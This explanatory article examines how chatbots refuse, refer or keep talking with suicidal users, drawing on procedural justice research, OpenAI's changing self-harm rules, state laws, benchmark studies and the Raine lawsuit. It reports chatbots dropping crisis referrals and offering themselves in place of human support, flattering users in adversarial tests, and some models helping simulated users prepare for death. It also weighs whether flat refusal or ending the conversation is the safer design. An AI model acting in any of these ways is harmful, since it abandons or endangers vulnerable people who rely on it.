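# Refusing or ending a conversation with a vulnerable chatbot user: what procedural justice research shows

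## What it means for a chatbot to say no, and what procedural justice claims

Every widely used chatbot declines some requests. Most refusals only briefly annoy the user, but how the chatbot declines may matter much more when the user is in distress. Companies that build chatbots must decide whether the chatbot should say no and stop there, keep talking, end the conversation or bring in a person. Procedural justice, a field of social psychology, bears on this choice. Since the 1970s, its researchers have studied how people respond to decisions by judges, police officers and employers, including decisions that go against them.

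In a hypothetical case, a student writes to a chatbot at two in the morning. She says that she has failed her final year, that nobody knows yet and that she cannot see herself getting through the week. Then she asks for help with a goodbye letter to her brother. The chatbot replies, "I can't help with that." When she asks why, it repeats the same sentence.

So far this is a refusal, meaning a reply that declines all or part of a request but leaves the conversation open. If the chatbot closed the conversation so that the student could send no more messages in it, that would be an ending. If the reply gave her the number of a crisis line, that would be a referral, meaning advice to contact a person or service outside the conversation, and she would decide whether to act on it. In an escalation, the company or the chatbot brings in someone else, such as a reviewer, a relative, a crisis service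 or the police, without waiting for her to act.

These steps are often combined. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to point people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain and to an online directory of helplines elsewhere. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, the conversation goes to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a further kind of escalation, a feature that lets adult users name someone to be notified when the user may need support.

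Refusals also differ in their wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of how language models decline requests, distinguishes between flat refusals, hedged refusals, and replies that put an explanation first, condemn the request as immoral or merely propose another topic. The student got a hard refusal, which is a plain statement that the chatbot will not help, with little or no reason. A soft refusal changes the subject or answers something safer without plainly saying no. In her case, it might have been a few kind lines about exam stress that never mentioned the letter. It is not obvious which would be worse for her, because the soft version hurts less but she may not realise that the chatbot has turned her down.

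Safe completion is OpenAI's name for an answer that declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest. In the student's case, it could mean declining to write the goodbye letter while offering to help her tell her brother how bad things are. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds that earlier messages can change what a request means. People also ask for goodbye letters when they leave a job or a city, so the student's request is alarming only because of what she wrote before it.

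### Who counts as a vulnerable user

A vulnerable user is a person whose distress, mental illness, age or dependence on the chatbot makes a badly handled reply more likely to harm them. The category is wide, and a person can become vulnerable within an evening. The best-known figures on its size come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

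| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. At the same rates, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one kind of sign. The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

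To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, which it calls taxonomies, and used a detection system to flag the ones that seemed to fit. The company calls the results initial estimates and warns that small changes in method can move them a lot. It also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose, with made-up error rates, that 15 users in 10,000 are planning suicide, and that a detector catches nine in ten of them and wrongly flags one in a hundred of everybody else. It will flag 13 or 14 people in danger and about 100 who are not. A chatbot that ended every flagged conversation would mostly be cutting off people who were not planning suicide. OpenAI's estimates also miss people who are in danger but type nothing that shows it.

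Age is another source of vulnerability. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most had told no one they did this. Few of them may have been in crisis, but for some, nobody outside the chatbot conversation may know that something is wrong.

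### What procedural justice claims

The student might complain about the outcome, because she thinks she should have had her letter. Or she might accept that the chatbot was right to decline but object that it asked her no questions and repeated a stock sentence when she wanted a reason. The second complaint is about procedural justice, which is the fairness of how an authority makes and delivers a decision, as distinct from the fairness of what it decides. Researchers also distinguish the fairness of an outcome from its favourability, which is whether people got what they wanted, so a refusal can be fair even when it is unwelcome.

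In the 1980s, a New Jersey arbitration program unintentionally showed how much people care about process. The state sent small car-accident claims to short, informal arbitration hearings, hoping to keep them away from trial. According to MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, the share of cases that ended in a private settlement fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would otherwise have settled wanted the hearing. In surveys, the litigants' most common motive was to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning.

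In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, the psychologist Tom Tyler drew on interviews with 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and found that they judged a procedure on several grounds at once. The usual list now has four grounds. Tyler's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* places voice and neutrality under the fairness of decision-making, and respect and trust under the fairness of personal treatment.

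Voice is the chance to tell one's side to the decision-maker, normally before the decision. The student had told part of her story, but the chatbot didn't ask for the rest. Neutrality means deciding by rules that apply to everyone, without prejudice or whim. Respect means being courteous and taking the person and the problem seriously. For trust, *Procedural Justice*, a briefing on policing, uses the phrase "conveying trustworthy motives", which is more exact because the person has to believe that the decision-maker is sincere and wants to do right by them. This could be difficult for a chatbot, since a user may well suspect that a refusal is meant to protect the company from a lawsuit.

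This list does not include giving reasons as a separate element. Reasons matter mainly for neutrality, since an authority that states its rule and explains how it applies gives people grounds to think that it did not decide on a whim. Workplace researchers later gave explanation more prominence. In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag argued that people judge how a decision-maker talks to them separately from the formal procedure, and in 1993 Jerald Greenberg split this personal side in two. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) define the two parts as interpersonal justice (the respectfulness and propriety of what an authority says) and informational justice (the truthfulness and adequacy of its explanations), so a reply can meet one standard without meeting the other.

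In practice, people do not fully separate respect from explanation. Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* (2012) reports that a model with four kinds of justice (outcome, procedure, respect and explanation) fitted employees' answers better than simpler models did, but also that ratings of respect and explanation had correlations in the 0.60s. If a survey finds that well-explained refusals seem fairer, courtesy may therefore account for some of the difference.

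According to a review of 45 studies that MacCoun cites, fair process matters most when a decision turns out badly for people, which is why this research is worth consulting about refusals. But accepting a decision is different from acting on it. In a Californian survey by Tyler and Yuen Huo, willingness to accept a legal authority's decision was linked to trust in the authority's motives (a coefficient of 0.46, where zero means no link after accounting for the other factors) and to fair treatment (0.32), but hardly at all to the fairness of the outcome (0.09). For compliance, all three coefficients were 0.12 or lower. If something similar holds for chatbots, a better refusal might leave the student less resentful but no more likely to call the crisis line.

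MacCoun also worries that authorities can use fair treatment as an easy way to get people to accept bad outcomes. He describes a settlement that was in doubt because the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and heard her out, and she agreed to the terms the lawyers had already set. The terms may have been good, but her agreement doesn't show that they were. Similarly, a chatbot user who accepts a refusal calmly may be no safer for it.

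### Why process might matter, and what follows for a machine

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, gave the first systematic account of procedural justice in 1975. They distinguished decision control, a direct say in the outcome, from process control, a say in what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. They asked American students to imagine various disputes and ways of resolving them. A strong majority said the fairest procedure was the one in which advocates argue each side's case and a neutral third party decides. People seemed willing to give up decision control if they could keep process control. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was instrumental, in that they thought people want process control because it gives them indirect influence over the outcome.

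On this account, inviting the student to say more should not help her once she realises that the chatbot cannot change its answer and nothing she says will get her the farewell letter. The invitation might well annoy her. Voice could still help where part of the answer remains open. A safe completion excludes the letter, but what she says about her brother and her week can shape the help she gets instead.

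Lind and Tyler, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), thought that self-interest could not explain all the findings, and they proposed a relational account. As Bobocel and Gosse explain it in *Procedural Justice* (2015), people draw part of their identity and self-worth from the groups they belong to, and they take an authority's treatment of them as a sign of their standing in the group. Being heard therefore has value in itself. This fits experiments in which people rated a procedure as fairer when they had a say, even though they did not expect it to alter the result. A chatbot with a fixed answer could still do the student some good by asking what had happened and giving an honest reason. A curt refusal could hurt her beyond the loss of the letter if she took it to mean that she did not matter enough to be asked.

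That prediction assumes the person cares about the authority's regard. MacCoun reports that process effects are generally stronger when people identify with the group in question and when the authority belongs to it, though he notes a study with contrary results. A chatbot does not clearly belong to any group. Someone who thinks of it as software might get no more from its politeness than from a cash machine's. Someone who relies on it as a confidant might feel its refusal as a friend's rejection, and the attachment figures suggest there could be a million such people in a week. The relational account's prediction therefore depends on what the user takes the chatbot to be.

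Lind and Tyler kept the instrumental motive and expected both motives to operate in the same encounter. Timing may affect which one is apparent. In a later study that MacCoun describes, people choosing a procedure beforehand wanted whichever would get them the best result, but once they knew the result, they judged the procedure by how they had been treated. If a company asked users in advance how they would like a chatbot to say no, their answers could easily differ from those they would give after being refused.

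### Three views of what the chatbot should do

Clinicians do not always agree on what makes a good reply. When they rated ChatGPT's responses to users in serious difficulty, OpenAI found that they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

Some people argue that a chatbot should decline to handle a crisis and refer the person to human help. Others want it to stay in the conversation, refusing only what is dangerous and helping with everything else. A third view is that a chatbot should be able to end the conversation when continuing would do more harm than stopping.

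The three views differ partly on whether talking to a chatbot keeps someone in crisis going until they reach another person or takes that person's place. They also differ on how reliably software can distinguish a dangerous request from an ordinary one, and on who should bear the harm when it gets this wrong. And they rest on different guesses about whether the student, after the chatbot refuses or ends the conversation, calls somebody or opens another chatbot and tells it less.

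## The case for refusing and referring the person to human help

People who favour this approach would have the chatbot answer the student in three or four sentences. It would tell her that it can't write the goodbye letter, that what she has described sounds serious, and that she should talk to a person tonight. It would give her a crisis line number but would not try to judge how much danger she is in.

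The main reason is that a chatbot knows too little to make that judgement. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, explains that clinicians assess suicide risk by combining what a person says with recent events, isolation, diagnoses and, above all, any history of suicide attempts and self-harm, which is the most reliable sign of future risk. Most chatbots have no access to that history. The student's messages could look the same whether she attempted suicide last spring or had never considered it before tonight.

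Clinicians predict suicide badly too, even with a full history. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. But clinicians differ from chatbots in ways that still support referral. A clinician has a duty of care, and the law sets limits on when and how they must act. They can also see the person again next week and revise a mistaken judgement. A chatbot has no comparable duty and may never hear from the student again.

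NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. The chatbot had information that her therapist lacked, but it did not have the therapist's duty of care. A referral might not have changed this, because she already had a therapist and would still have had to speak up herself.

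Chatbots also make mistakes that could be fatal. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or built up over a long conversation. *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support* reports that Common Sense Media and Stanford clinicians found a similar pattern and judged chatbots unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. Detection is improving, according to Axios' *Study* (2026), so this part of the argument may weaken with new releases, but those releases will not give chatbots a duty of care.

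The case for keeping the reply short is that a long conversation gives the chatbot more chances to make a mistake. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), testers trying to provoke failures held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small Google model. The model broke at least one safety standard in 18 of them, most often by flattering or going along with the user. Because the testers set out to cause such failures, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* suggests that stopping and firmly directing the person to human help might be more responsible for a system that can do little to keep anyone safe. It also acknowledges that continuing could allow time for a human responder to become available.

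### What lawmakers require

Clinicians and crisis services have pressed for referrals. The American Psychological Association warned in November 2025 against using chatbots as a substitute for professional care, according to Voss (2026) in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*. In Oregon, the crisis service Lines for Life and a coalition of behavioural health groups campaigned for a law on the subject, according to Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*. People can support referrals without believing that the chatbot should then say as little as possible, and the laws mostly don't specify how much it should say.

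California was the first state to pass a broad law on companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Customer service bots are exempt, but Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that the definition may cover general assistants. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, an operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many of these notices it issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

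SB 243 does not require the chatbot to end the conversation, but one reporting clause leans towards refusal because it requires operators to describe any protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A cautious company could read this as a reason to have its chatbot say nothing on the subject beyond the hotline number, although the law does not require that.

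By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that all twelve require operators to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when the signs are repeated or severe. The survey lists no duty to end the conversation in any of the twelve. The closest thing to such a duty may be the limits on chatbot sessions in a set of child-protection bills that California's governor signed in September 2026, which regulate children's internet use in general (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

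Oregon legislators considered a requirement much closer to ending the conversation, but dropped it. As introduced, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) required a chatbot to give a referral and "immediately interrupt" any conversation in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts. It did not specify whether the conversation could then resume. The sponsor told Jefferson Public Radio (2026) that the bill was meant to protect anyone expressing suicidal tendencies, not only young people. A version that the Oregon Legislative Assembly printed on 16 February instead required the chatbot to keep giving the referral until the user no longer expressed such thoughts.

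Ten days later a House committee changed the protocol again, by eight votes to none (Nieubuurt, 2026, *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*). The text that the Oregon Legislative Assembly passed, which takes effect in January 2027, requires one referral to the 988 line or, for users under 25, a youth line. If the user goes on expressing suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention". The law doesn't define "additional intervention", but the operator must design it using clinical best practice. Some summaries of the law are out of date. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546*, for example, still lists interrupting the conversation as a requirement.

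### What chatbots do when the person declines help

The laws are most specific about the first referral, and chatbots already give it almost every time. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements based on a standard clinical scale, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply.

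The scripted user then declined the referral, first saying "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user kept declining, up to ten times, as long as the chatbot's replies pointed to any person or service outside the conversation. Nepal and colleagues define a chatbot's persistence as the number of times it kept recommending help after the user declined it. Once a reply contained no referral, or after the tenth "no", the user sent ten messages about medieval history to see whether the chatbot would return to the referral.

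Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average persistence, at 9.94 out of ten, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, at 0.01. Eight chatbots dropped the referral after the first "no" at least half the time, while 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth "no". The table shows seven of the chatbots, from most to least persistent.

| Chatbot | Conversations with a referral after all ten "no"s | Replies urging outside help after a "no" | Replies asking about safety after a "no" | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
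|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 96.7% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 89.5% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.6% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash comes closest to what the refuse-and-refer view recommends. It repeatedly referred the user to human help, rarely asked whether the user was safe, and offered to continue the conversation in only 0.7% of its replies. Claude Opus 5.5 did almost the opposite. GPT-5.6 Sol usually urged outside help and asked about safety in the same stretch of conversation, which shows that a chatbot can do both.

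The persistence score can make a chatbot look more neglectful than it was. A single reply without a referral ended that part of the test, so a chatbot that would have raised the crisis line again two messages later scored the same as one that would never have mentioned it again. After the user changed the subject, Claude Opus 5.5 returned to the referral in 76% of its conversations and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.3%.

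Even the persistent chatbots seldom tried to find out why the user was declining help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear being forced to stay in a psychiatric hospital, and that calls which bring the police can be dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Others don't know that the lines exist. The chatbots in this test mostly skipped the persuasion step of Question, Persuade, Refer, a common training course that teaches members of the public to ask about suicide and persuade the person to accept help before connecting them to it.

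Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also much more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 means exactly opposite orderings). When the user declined help, for example, Claude Opus 5 answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked about safety. Just agreeing to keep talking did not count. Chatbots that kept up the referral longer received more of the script, including a line in which the user calls the chatbot the only one they can talk to, but the correlation was nearly as strong (−0.74) when Nepal and colleagues compared only the replies to the first "no".

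A correlation across 17 chatbots can't establish that one behaviour causes the other. Both may come from training a chatbot to be warm and to do what the user asks. But the combination is worrying for someone who already relies on a chatbot, because the chatbot stops mentioning other people while offering itself in their place.

In all five model lines that Nepal and colleagues tested in two versions, the newer version was less persistent in recommending help after a user said no. Most of the evidence for a real change comes from OpenAI's two lines, where persistence fell by about half. Both Claude lines started near zero, and Gemini Flash fell only slightly from near the maximum. The researchers cannot tell why persistence fell, or how much of it would be best. Chatbots persisted only a little more when the risk was more severe. They kept recommending help through 1.26 more refusals when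 a user had stated an intention to act than when a user had expressed a passive wish to be dead.

Real users would behave less uniformly than the script, since they explain themselves, soften or change their minds. A chatbot might also respond differently to someone with a history and a name. Nepal and colleagues accessed the models through a developer interface with no system prompt (the standing instructions a company adds to its own app), so people using the apps may see different behaviour. The researchers used a language model to classify the content of the replies and checked it against one person's reading of 100 replies. A separate model produced the persistence scores, and it agreed with the first on whether a reply contained a referral in 98.6% of cases.

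### Why another study found frequent failures

Five days before the date on Nepal and colleagues' paper, TIME published an article that seems to contradict it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. The article was based on *DistressBench*, a study by the AI data company Scale AI. According to Voss, in about 35% of test conversations the models recognised that a user was suicidal but did not direct them to a hotline.

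That overstates the failure. Rein and colleagues tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's side. For each conversation, clinicians also specified what a good reply should do, including which service or safety step it should offer. The headline figure, 35.3%, is the share of conversations in which the model missed at least one standard for offering help, counting only those where it had met every standard for recognising the crisis. A model could fail by suggesting a therapist when the clinician wanted an emergency service.

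The researchers examined 200 of these failures. In 94.5% of them, the model offered some route to human help, and in 77% it named a crisis line or emergency service. In 5.5% it offered no route, which works out at about 2% of the conversations where the model had recognised the crisis.

Nepal and colleagues counted any pointer to another person as a referral, even a passing mention of 988, whereas Rein and colleagues required the specific help a clinician had chosen. Rein and colleagues also graded only the last reply. In 21% of the multi-turn failures they examined, the model had offered a route to help earlier but not in its last reply, which resembles the dropped referrals in Nepal and colleagues' study. Rein and colleagues' conversations included hints of distress, psychosis and eating disorders, while Nepal and colleagues' opening lines were all direct. The two studies are therefore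 compatible. Chatbots nearly always mention human help when someone speaks openly of suicide, but the help they mention is often generic, and many later stop mentioning it.

### Whether people follow a referral

A referral helps only if the person acts on it, and many don't. Nepal and colleagues cite earlier research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide called it. Many patients who leave an emergency department after a suicidal crisis never attend their follow-up care. Programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes to it but have not, on average, changed their behaviour. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help, which researchers call help negation.

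None of this research measured referrals from chatbots. According to Voss, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a text-message crisis service, said it is unclear who follows up on these referrals and whether the handover works. The new laws in California, Oregon and Washington will not resolve this, because they require operators to count the referrals they give but not the people who then make contact.

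Low follow-through strengthens the main objection to this approach, that a referral can be a way of dismissing someone. The student has told a chatbot something she has told nobody else, and it gives her a phone number. If Lind and Tyler's relational account applies to chatbots, she may take this as a sign that she isn't worth listening to. Some users describe generic referrals in similar terms. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot that ends a conversation when it could help may harm the person by abandoning them.

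Defenders can reply that referring is still the least risky default. An unnecessary referral irritates the user, while a wrong judgement in a long conversation may lead to a death. Referral also suits a detector that raises many false alarms, since the people it wrongly flags only see a phone number they don't need. A company can have clinicians check a short standard reply in advance, which it can't do for every turn of an open-ended conversation. If the student calls, she reaches someone who is trained to assess her and can send help.

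This argument is persuasive about giving the referral, but less so about saying little else. If the student doesn't call, the short reply may leave her with nobody, and the company is unlikely to learn what happened because she has stopped typing. Brevity is safer only if being brushed off does less harm than a conversation that goes wrong, and we can't determine that by counting referrals.

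## The case for staying in the conversation and refusing only what is dangerous

A chatbot can refuse to write the student's goodbye letter and still help her. People who favour continued contact agree that it should decline to write the letter and give her a crisis line. They also want it to explain its refusal, ask what has happened and keep replying for as long as she wants to write.

They start from the fact that she chose to tell a chatbot. If the chatbot withdraws, she may decide that speaking up was a mistake and say less next time, to another chatbot or to her brother. She would then be in as much danger as before, but it would be harder for others to see.

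The people around a vulnerable user may not see what is wrong. The woman in NPR's report confided only in ChatGPT. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but they assumed she was worried about finding a job. Her case also shows a weakness in the argument for staying in the conversation, because what she disclosed never reached anyone who could act on it.

Talking might also get the student through the night. An intense urge to die often passes within hours, and crisis lines try to keep callers talking until it does. A chatbot lacks a counsellor's training, so it may not have the same effect, but at two in the morning she may have no one else to talk to.

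A conversation could also make a referral more likely to work. The chatbot might learn that a user is ashamed to ring her brother, and help her write him a two-line text instead. This is mostly a hope so far, since the chatbots Nepal and colleagues tested rarely asked what was keeping users from getting help.

Staying in the conversation is also kinder to people whom a detector flags by mistake. Someone who wants a goodbye letter for colleagues loses little if the chatbot asks a question before helping, but gets no help if it refuses.

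However, a chatbot that becomes someone's main support can take the place of other people, and a longer conversation gives it more chances to make a serious mistake. The case for staying therefore depends on whether a chatbot can keep talking while reliably withholding what is dangerous.

### How a safe completion works

A chatbot that judges only the request classifies it as allowed or forbidden, then complies in full or refuses in full. A request for a goodbye letter to a brother contains nothing forbidden, so this chatbot might write the student a moving one. If its developer forbade goodbye letters, it would refuse her, but it would also refuse a man who wants one because he is emigrating.

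Safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, shift the judgement from the request to the answer. In training, OpenAI penalises answers that break its safety rules and rewards the others for being helpful. A refusal that offers a useful alternative therefore scores better than a bare one. In the student's case, a safe completion would involve roughly these steps:

1. The chatbot reads her request together with her earlier messages and treats the letter as a possible suicide note.
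2. It considers which answers would add to the danger. A finished letter might, because writing one can be part of preparing to die. Talking about her brother would not.
3. It tells her that it won't write the letter, and why.
4. It helps with the rest, for instance by working out how she could tell her brother tonight that she isn't safe.
5. It reconsiders after each new message, since what she says next may change which help is safe.

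The third step distinguishes a safe completion from a soft refusal, which might leave her unaware that the chatbot had turned her down. OpenAI addresses a similar problem in its Model Spec, the company's formal framework for model behaviour (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model not to apply hidden instructions quietly if that would mislead the user, unless the instructions are explicitly confidential.

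The same version generally lets the model correct or translate text a user supplies, even text it would not write itself. But this exception does not override the rule on self-harm, so the student should not be able to get around the refusal by pasting in her own draft and asking for better grammar.

In a few simulated conversations, recent models still helped someone prepare for death. This tended to happen when the model treated the person's situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note to relatives. The research lab Transluce reported these results in August 2026, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users, many of them designed as difficult cases. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that clinical experts had helped to define.

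Safe completions also require more judgement than outright refusals, because the chatbot has to detect when its help becomes dangerous. A message telling her brother how bad things are could become a goodbye letter again after a few rounds of edits, each reasonable on its own.

### Reading a request in the light of earlier messages

The first of the five steps may be the hardest, because the warning sign can be forty messages back or in a different conversation. The October 2025 Model Spec gives an example in which a user says he has lost his job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy an everyday object, a question that would seem harmless on its own. A reply that expresses sympathy and suggests some shops counts as a violation. The approved reply expresses concern for his safety and points him to a helpline.

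In May 2026 OpenAI described two changes meant to help ChatGPT make such connections. It had trained ChatGPT, with advice from psychiatrists and psychologists, to recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation. It had also added "safety summaries", which are short factual notes, written by a separate model, about worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If the student had written on Monday that she couldn't go on, then asked for the letter in a new conversation on Thursday, a note from Monday would give ChatGPT a reason to treat Thursday's request differently.

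OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations involving suicide or self-harm. When the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. For threats to other people, the improvement was 16% in single conversations and 52% across several.

The announcement does not give the rates before the changes, so these gains are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and counted a response as safe if it was the one the company intended. The results therefore show that ChatGPT follows OpenAI's policy more closely, but not whether users are better off.

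In more than 4,000 evaluations, the safety summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to someone who has no idea why. In ordinary chats, at least, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

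### How OpenAI's written rule changed

OpenAI's instructions originally favoured refusal. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes the July 2022 and May 2024 guidelines and describes the February 2025 revision. The table lists these alongside OpenAI's self-harm rules from April and October 2025.

| Version | What it told the model about self-harm |
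|---|---|
| July 2022 | Give a refusal such as "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | Do not encourage or enable self-harm, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Do not encourage or enable self-harm (but self-harm does not appear on a new list of disallowed content) |
| April 2025 | Do not encourage or enable self-harm; tell users that they are not alone, and to seek immediate help if they are in imminent danger |
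| October 2025 | As in April, but also respond to indirect signs of risk; in mental health conversations, "never change or quit the conversation" |

The main change came in May 2024, when OpenAI stopped telling the model to close the subject and started telling it to keep the conversation open. Helping with self-harm was still unacceptable under the February 2025 revision, even though self-harm was missing from the section on limits, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said was meant to cover every reason for refusing. In the April text, the rule against helping appears under a separate heading about risky situations. In the example answer there, the model refuses a request for dangerous information, refers the user to a crisis line and offers to listen.

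The October 2025 version shows most clearly which replies OpenAI considers bad. In one example, an American user says that he has let everyone down again and might kill himself. The unacceptable replies include one that changes the subject and one that says the chatbot is not a therapist, encourages him to find one and gives him a crisis line. The second is close to the short referral that the refuse-and-refer view recommends.

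Yet the approved reply is fairly similar to the rejected one. It acknowledges his pain at greater length, suggests that he talk to someone he trusts, and gives two crisis contacts, but it doesn't ask him anything. In procedural justice terms, it offers him more respect but hardly any more voice, even though under the rule, the model should help users feel heard and explore what they are going through.

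The October 2025 version also gives the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm priority over the instruction never to quit if the two conflict. The ban is a root rule, which neither users nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can override. The instruction never to quit is only a default, which a company or user can replace with an explicit instruction.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants, which fits the work on safety summaries. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do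 not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new texts "philosophically and practically similar", though this judgment was about the whole document rather than self-harm. Mowshowitz quotes a passage under which the model should consider how a person might respond if given relevant information or a chance to think, as with someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The student might regret her letter in the same way, which would be a reason to slow down and talk. Under the same passage, the model should not treat its own prediction of what a person would decide as that person's decision.

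### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August and amended their complaint in October to allege that the company had weakened its protection for people in crisis to keep them using the product. If they are right, the rule this section has traced is part of what went wrong.

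The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI came to see refusals as interruptions that shortened people's use of ChatGPT and weakened their attachment to it. OpenAI replaced the refusal rule five days before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to the complaint, this gave the model contradictory orders to keep talking about self-harm and to avoid reinforcing it. It also alleges that after the February 2025 revision, Adam's use rose to more than 300 chats a day by April, from a few dozen a day in January, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

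Ostrovsky explains that the amendment changed the family's legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. Their lawyers would have to prove that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them. The plaintiffs expect to prove to a jury that OpenAI acted with "full knowledge" that deaths would follow, according to a statement Harrison Dupré quotes.

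The published rules support some of this. Just before a major launch, OpenAI did replace an instruction to refuse with an instruction to stay in the conversation. But the wording can't establish the motive. A company might make the same change because it thought "I can't answer that" was cruel to say to a suicidal teenager.

The objection that it is contradictory to keep talking while refusing dangerous requests is weaker. Crisis counsellors also keep people talking while refusing to help them die. Doing both may have been too hard for the models of 2024, but that would be a failure of training and testing rather than a contradiction.

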